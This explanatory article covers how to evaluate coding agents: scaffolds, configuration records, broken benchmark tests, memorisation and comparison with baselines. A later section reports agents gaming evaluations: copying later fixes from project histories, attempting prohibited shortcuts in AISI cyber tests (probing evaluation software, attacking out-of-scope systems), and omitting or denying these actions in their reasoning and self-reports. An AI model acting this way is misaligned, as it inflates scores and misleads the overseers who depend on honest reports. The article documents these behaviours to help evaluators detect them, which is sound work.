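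Models can rank differently under the two policies. In the results of Zhao and colleagues, Devstral-Small came last in mini-SWE-agent, solving 22 tasks, compared with 57 for Qwen3-Coder-Next and 49 for GLM-4.7-Flash. With each model in its best scaffold, Devstral came second with 54, behind Qwen with 63 and ahead of GLM with 51. Using the same scaffold for every model is equal treatment, but that scaffold may suit some models better than others.

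The best-scaffold policy can make comparisons unfair, because a company may spend weeks tuning the scaffold for its own model and an hour on its rival's. Each model should get the same number of scaffolds to try and the same tuning budget. The scaffolds should be tuned and chosen on tasks that aren't in the final test, because the best of several scores on the test itself may be partly luck.

Comparisons are misleading when they mix the two policies without saying so. In the main results of Dan and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.9% in OpenAI's own scaffold, while Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 94.9% in mini-SWE-agent. They label these as results for whole systems, but a reader who copied only the model names would lose that information.

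To test whether one model is better than another, testers should usually use the same scaffold for both. To support a claim about a product, they should use the scaffold that customers get. To show that a model is too weak to be dangerous, they should use the best scaffold anyone can find, because an attacker would look for it too.

### A configuration record

Two scores are directly comparable if their configurations match in everything except the part under test. Any other difference could explain a gap between the scores. Epoch AI makes such differences easier to spot by giving its test setup a version number. In February 2026, it upgraded the scaffold, environments and token limits behind its SWE-bench Verified results, and scores rose significantly. It re-tested key models, and its main chart now leaves out the older results by default.

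The record below covers the settings a reader would need. The example entries are for the fictional company that tested its agent on 50 bugs.

| Setting | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Source or benchmark version, and any dropped tasks | 50 bugs drawn at random from last year's closed reports, none dropped |
| Model | Exact version and dates of the runs | Version of 1 October, run on 12–14 October |
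| Reasoning effort | The name of the setting | High |
| Scaffold | Name, version, tools and how it shortens old history | Own scaffold 3.2, with a command line and a file editor; summarises history after 200,000 tokens |
| Prompt | Full text and any added hints | Published with the results, no hints |
| Limits | Tokens, steps, time and money per run, and what happens at the limit | $20 or two hours; the tests grade the patch as it stands |
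| Attempts | Runs per task, internal retries and who picks the final answer | One run, no retries |
| Machine faults | The rule for repeating a run | One repeat if the machine fails |
| Machines | Guaranteed and maximum memory, processors and number of parallel runs | 4 GB guaranteed, 12 GB maximum, two processors, ten runs at a time |
| Network | What the agent can reach | The model's server only |
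| Safeguards | On or off, and how refusals and fallbacks count | On; refusals count as failures, fallback disabled |
| Affected runs | Number that reached a limit, met a refusal, changed model or crashed | Four reached the cost limit, one refusal, no model changes or crashes |

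## Checking that the tasks and tests are sound

A faulty benchmark can make two evaluations misleading even if all their settings match. A verifier can reject a patch that fulfills the request (a false rejection) or accept one that doesn't (a false acceptance). Grading the gold patch rarely reveals either error, because the developer who wrote that patch usually wrote the tests to match it.

### Four common faults

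OpenAI sorted the faulty tasks it found in SWE-bench Pro into four groups:

| Fault | What goes wrong | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Strict tests | The tests require details of the original fix that the request leaves open | Correct patches fail |
| Incomplete request | The request omits something the tests check, and a reader could not reasonably infer it | Correct patches fail |
| Weak tests | The tests check only part of what the request asks for | Incomplete patches pass |
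| Misleading request | The request points to the wrong behaviour or contradicts the tests | Patches that follow the request fail |

The tests for the instance pylint-dev__pylint-4551 are strict enough to fail a correct solution. Pylint, which checks Python code, includes a tool called pyreverse that draws diagrams of a program's classes. The issue is a request for pyreverse to show type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The developer who fixed it put part of the work in a new function named `get_annotation`. The tests import that function by name, but the name doesn't appear in the issue. An agent that gets the diagrams right but names its function differently will fail, because the test file stops with an import error before any test runs.

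The task description for sympy__sympy-18199 covers only one of the three bugs that its tests check. The task concerns `nthroot_mod`, a function in the mathematics library SymPy that finds the numbers whose *n*th power leaves a given remainder when divided by *p*. The issue reports that the function misses the solution zero. The pull request fixed that bug and two others, and the tests cover all three. OpenAI found that models often fixed the reported bug correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

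Weak tests can let incorrect solutions pass. A SWE-bench Pro task asks the agent to make the music server Navidrome store the location of each album's artwork in its database. The only graded test checks that a scan of the music folder finds the file `cover.jpg`. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a patch by GPT-5.6 Sol that passed without creating the database column needed to store the location.

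A task description can mislead by a single character. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* mentions a task whose description calls for one space where the hidden test expects two, so an agent that follows the description fails.

### OpenAI's two audits

OpenAI's February 2026 audit covered the 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The reviewers found material faults in 82 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these the tests were too strict, in 26 the tests checked for work that the task description didn't mention, and seven had other problems. OpenAI judged that the faults made these tasks extremely hard or impossible even for the best model or engineer.

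The 59.4% applies only to tasks that were hard for o3. The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of the whole benchmark, and the true share could be higher because the audit did not review the other 362 tasks. An audit of hard tasks will also find few weak tests, because weak tests make tasks easier to pass.

The earlier estimate was much lower. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, written for Epoch AI, Brand and Denain (2025) checked 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the top five submissions had solved. They estimated that 5–10% of the benchmark was faulty. They judged only 14 of the 40 hard tasks (35%) invalid, although they tried to count every doubtful case, so the two audits evidently differed in more than the choice of tasks.

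In the July audit of SWE-bench Pro, an automated filter checked the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. OpenAI then had the flagged tasks reviewed in two separate ways. In the first review, AI agents ran tests and inspected the project's code several times per task, and a researcher made the final decision, marking 200 tasks as broken (27.4% of the public tasks). In the second, five engineers reviewed each task and marked 249 as broken (34.1%). OpenAI summarised the share of broken tasks as about 30% and withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

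Later work supports a figure of that size. Dan and colleagues, some of whom work for Pro's maker, Scale AI, repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks (66%). Of those 480, 247 mainly had problems in the grading setup, such as scripts that ran far more tests than necessary. About 190 tasks (26% of the 731) had the kinds of fault OpenAI had looked for.

*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) looked only for overly strict tests. It gave two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, each task's description and tests, and flagged the task if both models judged that a reasonable correct fix could fail the tests. This flagged 23% of tasks in Verified and 35% in Pro. One flagged Django task asks only that a date field not crash when someone enters a huge year, but the test requires the exact text "0-0-0" in response. On tasks that people had already assessed, the method caught 89% of those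 with overly strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. The 4% was measured on Verified, so the rate of wrong flags on Pro could be higher.

### How often verifiers give the wrong verdict

The share of faulty tasks doesn't show how many verdicts are wrong, because a faulty task's tests can still accept a correct solution or reject a wrong one. In May 2026, Datacurve, the startup that makes DeepSWE, checked whether the verdicts were right. According to VentureBeat, it drew 30 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro and 30 from DeepSWE, and ran ten model configurations three times on each task. A language model judged whether each patch solved the problem. Datacurve reported 8.5% false acceptances and 24% false rejections on SWE-bench Pro, compared with 0.3% and 1.1% on DeepSWE.

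Datacurve was comparing a competitor's benchmark with its own, and no engineer made the judgements. The roughly 900 attempts per benchmark come from only 30 tasks, so a few bad tasks could account for much of the error. But Datacurve published its data and the agents' transcripts, so others can check its work.

Outsiders have since found problems in DeepSWE. In *Auditing DeepSWE*, kimjune011 (2026) graded the benchmark's 113 reference solutions and found that 4 failed their own verifiers, even when run alone. The cause could be a faulty task, an unreliable test or a change in the environment. All 113 had failed in the first run because the auditor's test machine was missing a piece of software. The whole check took less than an hour and cost less than a dollar.

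Yao and colleagues raise a more serious doubt about whether patches that pass the tests meet the request. Their system, TestJack, takes a patch that has passed, lists what the request requires, and writes new tests for anything the patch may have missed. It keeps a test only if the reference solution passes it, and a second AI agent checks that the request supports it. TestJack overturned 34.4% of 4,487 passes by frontier models. The share was 7.6% on Verified, 29.2% on Pro and 43.5% on DeepSWE.

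The results TestJack overturned make up about 20% of all DeepSWE attempts, including failures, compared with Datacurve's 0.3%. In one task, the agent has to add a new way of storing web cookies that works wherever the library accepts cookies. The official tests use it only when creating a client, and nine patches that passed them crashed when a user supplied the cookies with an individual request. Since the reference solution passes TestJack's added tests, many of the faults TestJack found are probably real, and 0.3% looks too low.

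But 43.5% may be too high. Yao and colleagues found that 29 of the 113 DeepSWE requests leave some behaviour unspecified, and a cheaper version of TestJack often disagreed with the full version about which passes to overturn. The exact rate depends on how strictly the auditor reads the request.

Weak tests are an old problem. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write extra tests for SWE-bench Lite and Verified, then looked for patches that behaved differently from the gold patch. It found 36 tasks with insufficient tests and 345 wrong patches that had counted as passes. Some of the errors came from the program that reads the test output, which in one Django task had mistaken the comment "Regression for #9362" for the name of a test. *SWE-ABS* (2026) used stronger tests and sampled 100 patches that the original tests had accepted but the new ones rejected. Of these, 46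 contained logic errors and 29 were incomplete fixes.

Correcting a benchmark score requires examining both passes and failures. TestJack and UTBoost examine only passes, so they can only lower a score. TestJack reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's result on Verified from 80.5% to 74.4%. Aggarwal and Hu examined only failures, so their correction raises scores. They loosened the tests they had flagged as too strict and regraded 2,186 failed patches from the top 30 Verified submissions, and 61% passed. Counting those as solved would add 6.6 to 12 percentage points to each submission's score. This is an upper limit, because a looser test also lets some wrong patches through. When they loosened tests that neither model had flagged, 29% of failed patches passed.

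### What verdict errors do to a score

An agent's passes come from two sources, correct patches that the verifier accepts and incorrect patches that it should have rejected. So

$$\text{observed} = \text{true} \times (1 - \text{false rejection rate}) + (1 - \text{true}) \times \text{false acceptance rate}$$

Here "true" is the share of patches that are correct. The false rejection rate is the share of correct patches that fail the tests, and the false acceptance rate is the share of incorrect patches that pass them.

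Suppose a benchmark rejects 24% of correct solutions and accepts 8.5% of incorrect ones. An agent with a true score of 60% would score 49% (0.6 × 0.76 + 0.4 × 0.085), and an agent with a true score of 80% would score 62.5%. Both scores are too low, and the gap between the agents shrinks from 20 points to 13.5. The measured gap equals the true gap multiplied by one minus the sum of the two error rates, so a benchmark with many verdict errors makes agents look more alike than they are.

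Datacurve's figures must be shares of all attempts, not rates of this kind, although VentureBeat words them as such rates. VentureBeat also reports that the verifier was wrong on about 32% of all attempts, which is roughly the sum of 24% and 8.5%. If 24% of correct patches had failed and 8.5% of incorrect ones had passed, the overall error would be between 8.5% and 24%. As shares of all attempts, the figures put the observed score for the whole sample 15.5 points below the true one.

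The rates needed for the formula are therefore higher than 24% and 8.5%, and they depend on how many attempts passed. If half passed, the true score on the sample was 65.5%, the false rejection rate was 24/65.5, or about 37%, and the false acceptance rate was 8.5/34.5, or about 25%. At those rates, true scores of 60% and 80% would appear as about 48% and 56%, so a 20-point gap would shrink to less than 8 points.

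The formula assumes the error rates are the same for every agent, which is doubtful. If at least 24% of correct patches failed for every agent, even a perfect agent couldn't score more than 76% on Pro, yet Claude Mythos 5 scored 80.3%.

### Scores above the apparent ceiling

A similar calculation can be done with OpenAI's audits. If 82 of the 500 Verified tasks are nearly impossible, a score much above 83.6% is surprising. Mythos 5 scored 95.5%, so it failed about 22 tasks. Even if all of those were among the 82, it passed at least 59 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers had judged nearly impossible or worse.

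A model that scores 80.3% on Pro fails 144 tasks. Roughly 219 of Pro's tasks are broken, so the model must have passed at least 75 of them, or about a third.

The Pro figure needs a correction because OpenAI's "broken" tasks include some with weak tests, which make passing easier. The AI agents named weak tests as the main fault in 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks, and the engineers did so in 9.4%. Without those tasks, about 170 broken tasks remain by the agents' count and 180 by the engineers'. The model must have passed at least 26 of the 170 (15%) or 36 of the 180 (20%). A pass rate that high is still hard to explain if the tasks reject correct work.

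There are several possible explanations, and more than one may apply:

- The reviewers may have been too harsh. A requirement that the request omits may be clear from nearby code or from the project's habits.
- The agent may have guessed well. If most programmers would pick the same name or error message as the original developer, a strict test will reject few patches.
- The agent may have memorised the original fix or found it during the test.
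- The tests may have been weak as well as strict, so that a patch could pass without doing all the work.
- The developer may have repaired or dropped some of the faulty tasks before running the test.

The available evidence doesn't settle how much each one contributes. The top 30 Verified submissions solved an average of 31% of the tasks that Aggarwal and Hu flagged, compared with 88% of the others, so strict tests often make a task harder to pass but don't always make it impossible. Some faults do stop every system. Dan and colleagues repaired the instructions for 27 tasks. Before the repair, every configuration they tried failed 18 of these tasks. Afterwards, all the frontier systems solved 15 of those 18.

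Aggarwal and Hu suggest asking models to supply the missing details from the issue alone, then again with access to the project's code. If a model can supply a detail only with the code, it probably inferred the detail from the code, whereas if it can do so without the code, it guessed or remembered the detail. Comparing models released before and after the fix became public could help distinguish guessing from remembering.

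Removing the 82 faulty tasks would not make Verified useful for ranking the strongest models. Mythos 5 would score between 94.6% and 100% on the other 418, which leaves little room for a stronger model to score higher.

### Auditing a benchmark before using it

Few testers can review every task, but a modest sample will show whether wrong verdicts are common enough to matter. Reviewers need graded attempts at the sampled tasks, ideally by agents from several companies, because one agent's patches may reveal only some of the faults in the tasks and tests.

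1. Rule out problems with the setup by grading the gold patches and some irrelevant patches. If every task fails, suspect the machine first.
2. Write down what counts as a fault before reading any attempts. The four faults above are a good start, with an extra label for unclear cases.
3. Draw one random sample of failures and one of passes, perhaps 40 of each. Choosing the most suspicious cases would find more faults but could not show how common they are.
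4. For each failure, read the request and the patch before looking at the tests or the gold patch. Then find the check that failed and decide whether the request or the existing code settles what it requires.
5. For each pass, list everything the request requires and mark what the tests cover. Write new tests for the rest, and discard any that the gold patch fails or that the request doesn't support.
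6. Confirm each suspected fault by running code, a rule that *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) applies to the training tasks in SWE-Gym. For a strict test, this means producing a reasonable fix that the test rejects. For a weak test, it means producing a new test that the passing patch fails.
7. Have two people judge each case separately and record where they disagree.

Models can do much of the first reading, preferably two from different companies. In Aggarwal and Hu's check on sound tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol alone wrongly flagged 18%, and requiring Claude Opus 5.5 to agree reduced that to 4%. People should still decide the cases that affect the result. Dan and colleagues' engineers spent 404 hours on 200 flagged tasks, or about two hours each. At that rate, auditing 80 attempts entirely by hand could take about 160 hours.

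The two samples give a corrected score:

$$\text{corrected} = \text{observed} \times (1 - w) + (1 - \text{observed}) \times r$$

where *w* is the share of audited passes that were wrong and *r* is the share of audited failures that were actually correct. These shares are not the error rates in the earlier formula, which start from correct and incorrect patches rather than from passes and failures.

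Suppose an agent scores 70%, and the audit finds that 4 of 40 passes were wrong and 10 of 40 failures were correct. The corrected score is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.25, or 70.5%. The score barely changes, even though about 14.5% of the verdicts were wrong, because the two kinds of error nearly cancel out. They might not cancel for another agent, so the tester should audit each agent in a close comparison. The samples are also small, so finding 10 correct patches among 40 failures is consistent with a true share anywhere from about 14% to 40%.

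If the audit finds many faults, the tester can drop the affected tasks or repair them. Dan and colleagues usually corrected the request rather than the tests, because loosening a test changes what the benchmark measures. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the gold patch, then solved the task from the new text. They kept the repair only if that engineer's solution passed the hidden tests. After any repair, the tester has to rerun every agent on the new version, since the old request may have caused some agents to build the wrong thing and fail.

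## Checking that the agent solved the task itself

A verifier checks only the final result, so even a sound one will pass a correct patch that the agent copied. The model may have learned the answer in training, or the agent may have found it during the run or used a prohibited shortcut to satisfy the verifier. Showing that one of these could have happened is much easier than showing that it did.

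| Why the pass was unearned | Evidence that it was possible | Evidence that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| The answer was in the training data | The task and its fix were public before the model's training ended | The model reproduces details of the fix that nobody gave it |
| The answer was reachable during the run | The agent had internet access, or its files included the fix | The transcript shows the agent opening the answer |
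| The agent took a prohibited shortcut | The test setup left a way around the task | The transcript shows a prohibited action that led to the pass |

### Many possible leaks, few confirmed ones

*Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (Yang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) audits nine configurations on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares agents on coding, web, science and customer-service tasks. For each one, it checks whether answers could have reached the model in training, whether the agent could look them up during a run, and whether the test software revealed them, for example in the prompt. The audit does not cover prohibited shortcuts.

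They rated a route "closed" only if complete evidence showed it was blocked, and none of the 27 ratings was "closed". Looking up answers during a run was fully possible in seven configurations and partly possible in the other two. But they confirmed leaks in only four configurations, including the airline tasks of τ-bench, and in all four the test software caused the leak.

Neither the 27 ratings nor the four confirmed cases give a contamination rate. The ratings partly reflect poor record-keeping, because a route with missing records could not count as closed. The four confirmed cases are a minimum, because the evidence was inconclusive for four of the other five configurations. On one benchmark, for example, records show an agent visiting copies of the test 29 times, but it used a different scaffold from the one under audit, so the auditors left that case undecided.

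### What models remember

To test how much of SWE-bench Verified models had memorized, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task. GPT-5 was given the fix and the tests, and could try different prompts over up to 15 turns per task. Another model judged how much each answer revealed beyond the prompts, and OpenAI also checked whether GPT-5 had given too much away. All three models reproduced the original fix or exact task details for some tasks. Given part of one sentence from a Django issue, GPT-5.2 wrote the exact two lines that fixed the bug. These examples show that the models had been exposed to some tasks, but OpenAI published no count, so we don't know how common this was.

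Some of the examples are stronger evidence than others. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and several lines of code from the astronomy library Astropy almost perfectly. But the fix for that task consisted of deleting those lines, so Opus could have memorized them from an older version of Astropy without having seen the fix.

In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) compared what models recall about tasks inside and outside the benchmark. They gave ten models each issue and the project's name, but no code, and asked which file needed changing. The best model was right for 76% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, but no model exceeded 53% on tasks from seven other popular Python projects, according to the paper's summary.

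An issue sometimes names the file, so they also gave results without those cases. OpenAI's o3 then scored as follows:

| Tasks | Correct file |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 70% |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 63% |
| Mostly newer tasks from the same projects | 50% |
| Tasks from other popular projects | 47% |

Newer tasks from the same projects were almost as hard for o3 as tasks from elsewhere, so familiarity with the projects can't explain most of the gap. OpenAI's reviewers chose Verified's tasks for their clear descriptions, which might make the relevant code easier to locate, but o3 also did well on the other SWE-bench tasks, which nobody had selected for clarity. Differences in issue length or in the number of files changed could still account for some of the gap.

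Yang and colleagues tried to remove these differences. They paired Verified tasks with bug fixes of similar date and size from the same projects, and dropped every pair in which either issue named the file to be fixed. On the remaining 100 pairs, GPT-4.1 found the right file within three guesses for 71% of the Verified tasks and 61% of the comparison tasks. The 95% interval for this 10-point gap is −3 to +23, so the result is consistent with no gap or a large one. The comparison tasks were also public, and if GPT-4.1 had memorised some of them, the gap would understate the effect of memorisation.

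Recall of code is harder to score than recall of file names. Liang and colleagues asked models to rewrite missing functions and measured how much of the wording matched the real fix. The highest overlap was 34.9% on Verified and 18.2% on the newer tasks, but any correct fix will share some wording with the original. Yang and colleagues used a stricter measure that counted only exact matches of distinctive lines. It flagged only one of the five responses in which human reviewers had seen signs of the original fix. They took this as a failure of their measure rather than as evidence that copying was rare.

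### Why recall doesn't show how many points memory added

A model that remembers a task's fix might have solved the task anyway. Suppose a model remembers the fixes for 90 of the 500 Verified tasks. If it could have solved 80 of them without remembering the fixes, memory added 10 tasks to its score, or 2 percentage points. If it could have solved only 30, memory added 60 tasks, or 12 points. A recall test would give the same result in both cases. The direct way to distinguish them is to train the same model again without the answers, which outsiders can't do.

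Memory is easiest to detect when the issue doesn't contain enough information to pass. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them requires a new Django parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning mentioned that Django might have added this parameter around version 4.1. If all 31 passes depended on memory, memory added 6.2 points to the score. But some may have been good guesses, and memory may also have helped with ordinary tasks, so the true figure could be lower or higher.

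If memorisation helped a lot, we might expect agents to do better on older tasks, whose fixes have been online for longer. Liu and colleagues detected no such effect. The correlation between a task's year and the share of the top ten agents that solved it was −0.069, with a 95% interval from −0.148 to +0.012. This is only weak evidence against memorisation, because every task in the benchmark was public by 2023 and the models behind the top agents could have seen even the newest fixes.

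Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, disguised the projects instead. They reworded each issue, renamed files and functions, and reordered and rewrote some of the code, while keeping the bug and the tests. For example, a class called `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. Scores on Verified fell by 6.0 to 11.2 points for three models and by 14.4 points for a fourth, which they tested only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage. When they tested each change separately, renaming lowered scores the most and rewording the issue had almost no effect.

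The disguise also prevents a model from using legitimate knowledge. A programmer who knows Django well would work more slowly if somebody renamed everything in it. To check whether the disguise simply made tasks harder, Chen and colleagues tested GPT-5.4-mini on 110 tasks created after its release. It solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. This check is useful but small. On Verified, the same model lost about a quarter of its successes when the tasks were disguised. A similar loss here would be only four or five tasks, which chance could easily hide. The drops on Verified therefore reflect every kind of familiarity, and the share due to memorised fixes is unknown.

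A large drop in score from an old benchmark to a new one is even harder to interpret. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 39% on SWE-bench Pro and zero on DeepSWE. VentureBeat presents this as a sign that some models benefit from easier and possibly contaminated tests. But difficulty alone could explain the zero score, because DeepSWE's reference solutions add 668 lines on average, compared with 120 for SWE-bench Pro.

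### Answers left within reach

When an agent looks up an answer during the run, the transcript usually shows it. SWE-bench Pro's containers included each project's full history, which contained the developers' later fix. Datacurve's audit of Pro's verdicts, which covered about 90 runs per model, also flagged runs in which the agent retrieved this fix. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 each did so in more than 12% of the reviewed runs. These runs made up about 25% of Opus 4.6's passes and 18% of Opus 4.7's. Gemini models retrieved the fix in about 1% of runs, and GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 in none.

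Twelve per cent of 90 runs is only about 11, so the exact rates are uncertain. Lookups seem to have added at most about 12 points to either Opus score in this sample, and less if Opus could have solved some of those tasks unaided. Claude Opus 4.8 lost a similar amount, 14 points, in Cursor's restricted test.

Programmers read project histories all the time, so it is debatable whether the agents did anything wrong. But NIST, the US government's standards institute, argues that if an agent solves a task in a way the evaluator didn't intend, the score may not measure what the evaluator wanted, whether or not the agent deliberately broke a rule. Such loopholes also make comparisons between models unfair, because a model that doesn't use them gets a lower score.

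The same fault led to a public correction in January 2026. The developers of IQuest-Coder-V1, an open-source coding model, had reported 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified. aicybr's *IQuest-Coder-V1*, a review of the model, explains that the developers had used outdated containers, which gave the model access to later versions of the projects. They reran the test in the official environment and corrected the score to 76.2%, the figure also given in the *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

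The correction removed 26 of the 407 passes. Lookups may not explain all 26, because single-run scores on this benchmark can vary by several points. The developers had published the transcripts of the original runs, so outsiders could check what the model had done.

### Prohibited shortcuts in cyber tests

In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* examined how often agents break the rules of its cyber tasks. AISI counts an action as cheating if it is outside the task's scope or against the stated rules, and the agent uses it to reach the goal in an unintended way. The definition doesn't require intent to deceive. A language model read the record of each run and flagged attempts to cheat, and AISI tested this monitor on examples that people had already identified.

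All five models attempted shortcuts in some runs, although nobody had prompted them to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates:

| Model | Runs with an attempted shortcut |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% (67 of 475) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The attempts included searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems outside the task and probing the evaluation software. AISI treats the rates as minimums because the monitor may have missed some cases. But the rates include failed attempts, so GPT-5.4's 14.1% doesn't mean its score was 14 points too high. AISI also reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results. As far as it knows, none of its published results includes a successful shortcut, though it can't rule out one that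 nobody noticed.

One agent was especially persistent on a task that had no legitimate solution because AISI had misconfigured it. The agent tried to reach AISI's evaluation systems from outside and set off a security alert. Some researchers make tasks impossible on purpose, because an agent can then pass only by cheating. NIST describes a study by Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic in which some leading models cheated on most such tasks, and more capable models generally cheated more. AISI found no clear link between capability and cheating on its own tasks. Both findings may be right, since an impossible task gives an agent no way to succeed except by cheating.

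Asking the model afterwards whether it solved the task itself is not a reliable check. AISI found that models did not consistently admit to attempting prohibited actions, and described their attempts as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was also incomplete. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning for the prohibited action in 87% of cases, and that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning contained no sign of it in 40%. A reviewer therefore has to read the record of the agent's actions as well as its reasoning.

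### Six precautions and their gaps

New or private tasks are the main protection against answers in the training data. But new tasks lose this protection once they are published, and testing a closed model on private tasks means sending them to the developer's servers. OpenAI recommends protecting published files with passwords and adding canary strings, which are unique markers that can keep a benchmark out of training data, but only if developers filter for them. OpenAI's probe found fewer and milder signs of memorisation on SWE-bench Pro than on the older SWE-bench Verified, and no model reproduced a complete Pro fix word for word. However, Pro was still vulnerable because its own containers held answers.

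Cutting off the network stops agents from finding answers online. Yang and colleagues ran 40 web searches about 20 SWE-bench tasks. In 35 of them, the top ten results included a page about the task, and seven searches led directly to the solution. Blocking individual sites helps less, since copies may exist elsewhere. Still, NIST reports that Scale AI saw performance fall by about 15% on some question-answering benchmarks when it blocked one site that hosted many of them. Even without a network, an agent can use answers that the model has memorized or that are already in the container. Some testers also want agents to have a connection, as AISI did in the cyber tests that led to its July 2026 incident.

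Testers should also remove answers from the agent's environment. DeepSWE supplies each project without its later history, as Epoch AI does in its runs of Verified. The IQuest-Coder case shows that testers can keep using outdated containers after others have fixed the problem. Testers also need to check prompts, examples and the scaffold, because the four leaks that Yang and colleagues confirmed were there. Even a careful search can miss copies in places nobody thought to check.

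Stating the rules shows the agent what is prohibited and gives reviewers a standard to apply, but it doesn't prevent violations. In one of AISI's runs, GPT-5.6 Sol considered whether an action would break the rules, then took a different prohibited action. A broad rule can also discourage useful work. SWE-bench Pro's prompt tells agents not to modify the tests. On that benchmark, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 wrote and ran new tests in only 28% and 18% of runs, compared with more than 80% on DeepSWE. VentureBeat attributes the gap to the instruction, although the difference in tasks may also have contributed.

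Transcript review can catch lookups and shortcuts that got past the other precautions, but a small sample can easily miss them if they are rare. If 1% of passes came from lookups or shortcuts, a reviewer who reads 50 passes at random has about a 60% chance of seeing none of them (0.99⁵⁰). A practical method is to run an automated monitor on every transcript, then have people read all the flagged runs and a random sample of the rest. The random sample gives an idea of how much the monitor misses. But a transcript rarely shows whether a model remembered a fix or worked it out, and reviewers can miss a shortcut that looks like ordinary work.

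Finally, the tester should report the score with and without the disqualified runs. Suppose the fictional company with 31 fixes out of 50 reviews its transcripts and finds that the agent copied four of the fixes from leftover project files.

| Treatment of the four runs | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as passes | 31 / 50 | 62% |
| Count them as failures | 27 / 50 | 54% |
| Leave them out | 27 / 46 | 59% |

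The 54% is the safest figure to advertise, but it may be too low because the agent might have fixed some of the four bugs itself. Leaving the runs out assumes that those bugs were about as hard as the others. The company could resolve this by removing the files and running the agent on all 50 bugs again. When shortcuts are common, there may be no usable score until someone reruns the test. AISI notes that shortcuts significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. None of the three figures corrects for fixes the model had memorised or shortcuts the reviewers missed.

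## Comparing a result with published and human baselines

Even when a score passes all these checks, it may be higher than an older system's only because the two tests differed. The surest way to find out is to rerun the older system alongside the new one. The tester can then use the rerun as the baseline and the published figure to check their own setup.

### Matching a published result

The comparison has five steps:

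1. Pick the strongest published result that bears on the claim.
2. Match its benchmark version, instances, number of attempts, token and time limits, and tools.
3. Run the older system in this setup and see whether it gets its published score.
4. Run the new agent in the same setup.
5. If the new agent scores higher, change one part at a time to find out which part caused the gain.

Which model scores higher can depend on which published result a tester uses. GPT-5.5 has three scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1, ranging from 81% to 83.4%. Claude Opus 4.8's 82.7% is above the lowest and below the other two. A tester should compare against the highest, because the rival developer will use that one.

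When two models are tested with different numbers of attempts or different tools, one model's lead can more than double. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 scores 88.0% on BrowseComp, a test of finding facts on the web, with one agent, and 93.3% with several agents working together. GPT-5.5 scores 84.4%, but the number of agents isn't stated. Mythos 5 therefore leads by 3.6 points with one agent or 8.9 points with several.

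The tester should run the older system first, because after seeing the new agent score higher, they have little reason to look for faults that lowered the older system's score. Single-run scores can vary by several points, so one run rarely shows whether the reproduction worked. The tester should average several runs and decide beforehand how close the average must be to the published score.

Changing one thing at a time also works when people are part of the system. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Bravansky and Mahamud gave each participant eight working hours to speed up the same model-training script, and randomly assigned them to use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6. Participants with Fable took about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus achieved in eight. This was only a pilot, but the random assignment guards against better engineers being concentrated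 in one group.

### An invented example: 64% against 58%

A fictional company's new agent scores 64% on a benchmark where the best published score is 58%. The agent has a new model, a new scaffold and a larger token budget. The company reruns the model behind the 58% score with the new scaffold and budget, and it scores 62%. So the scaffold and budget account for 4 of the 6 points, and the new model accounts for the other 2.

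Running the new model in the old setup would complete the comparison:

| | Old setup | New setup |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 58% | 62% |
| New model | ? | 64% |

If the missing score is 60%, the new model is 2 points better in both setups. If it is 58%, the new model is better only in the new setup, perhaps because it makes better use of the extra tokens. A customer who won't pay for those tokens would then gain nothing from the new model.

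The company can split the 4 points in the same way. If the older model scores 61% with its old scaffold and the larger token budget, 3 of the 4 points came from the budget, and any competitor could get them by using more tokens. A fair announcement would be "64%, compared with 62% for the older model in the same setup". The company would still have to show that the 2-point lead isn't due to chance.

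### When reproduction fails or the model is gone

Suppose the older model scores 53% in the tester's copy of the old setup, 5 points below its published score. If the publisher released the model's patches, the easiest check is to grade them again in the tester's setup. If they score 58%, the grading works and the difference arose while the agent was running. If they score 53%, the problem is in the tests or the machines.

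The next check is to compare verdicts instance by instance. Extra failures concentrated in one project suggest a broken environment. Failures spread across all projects are more likely to come from a lower token limit, a different reasoning effort or a changed model version. The publisher may be able to supply a missing setting.

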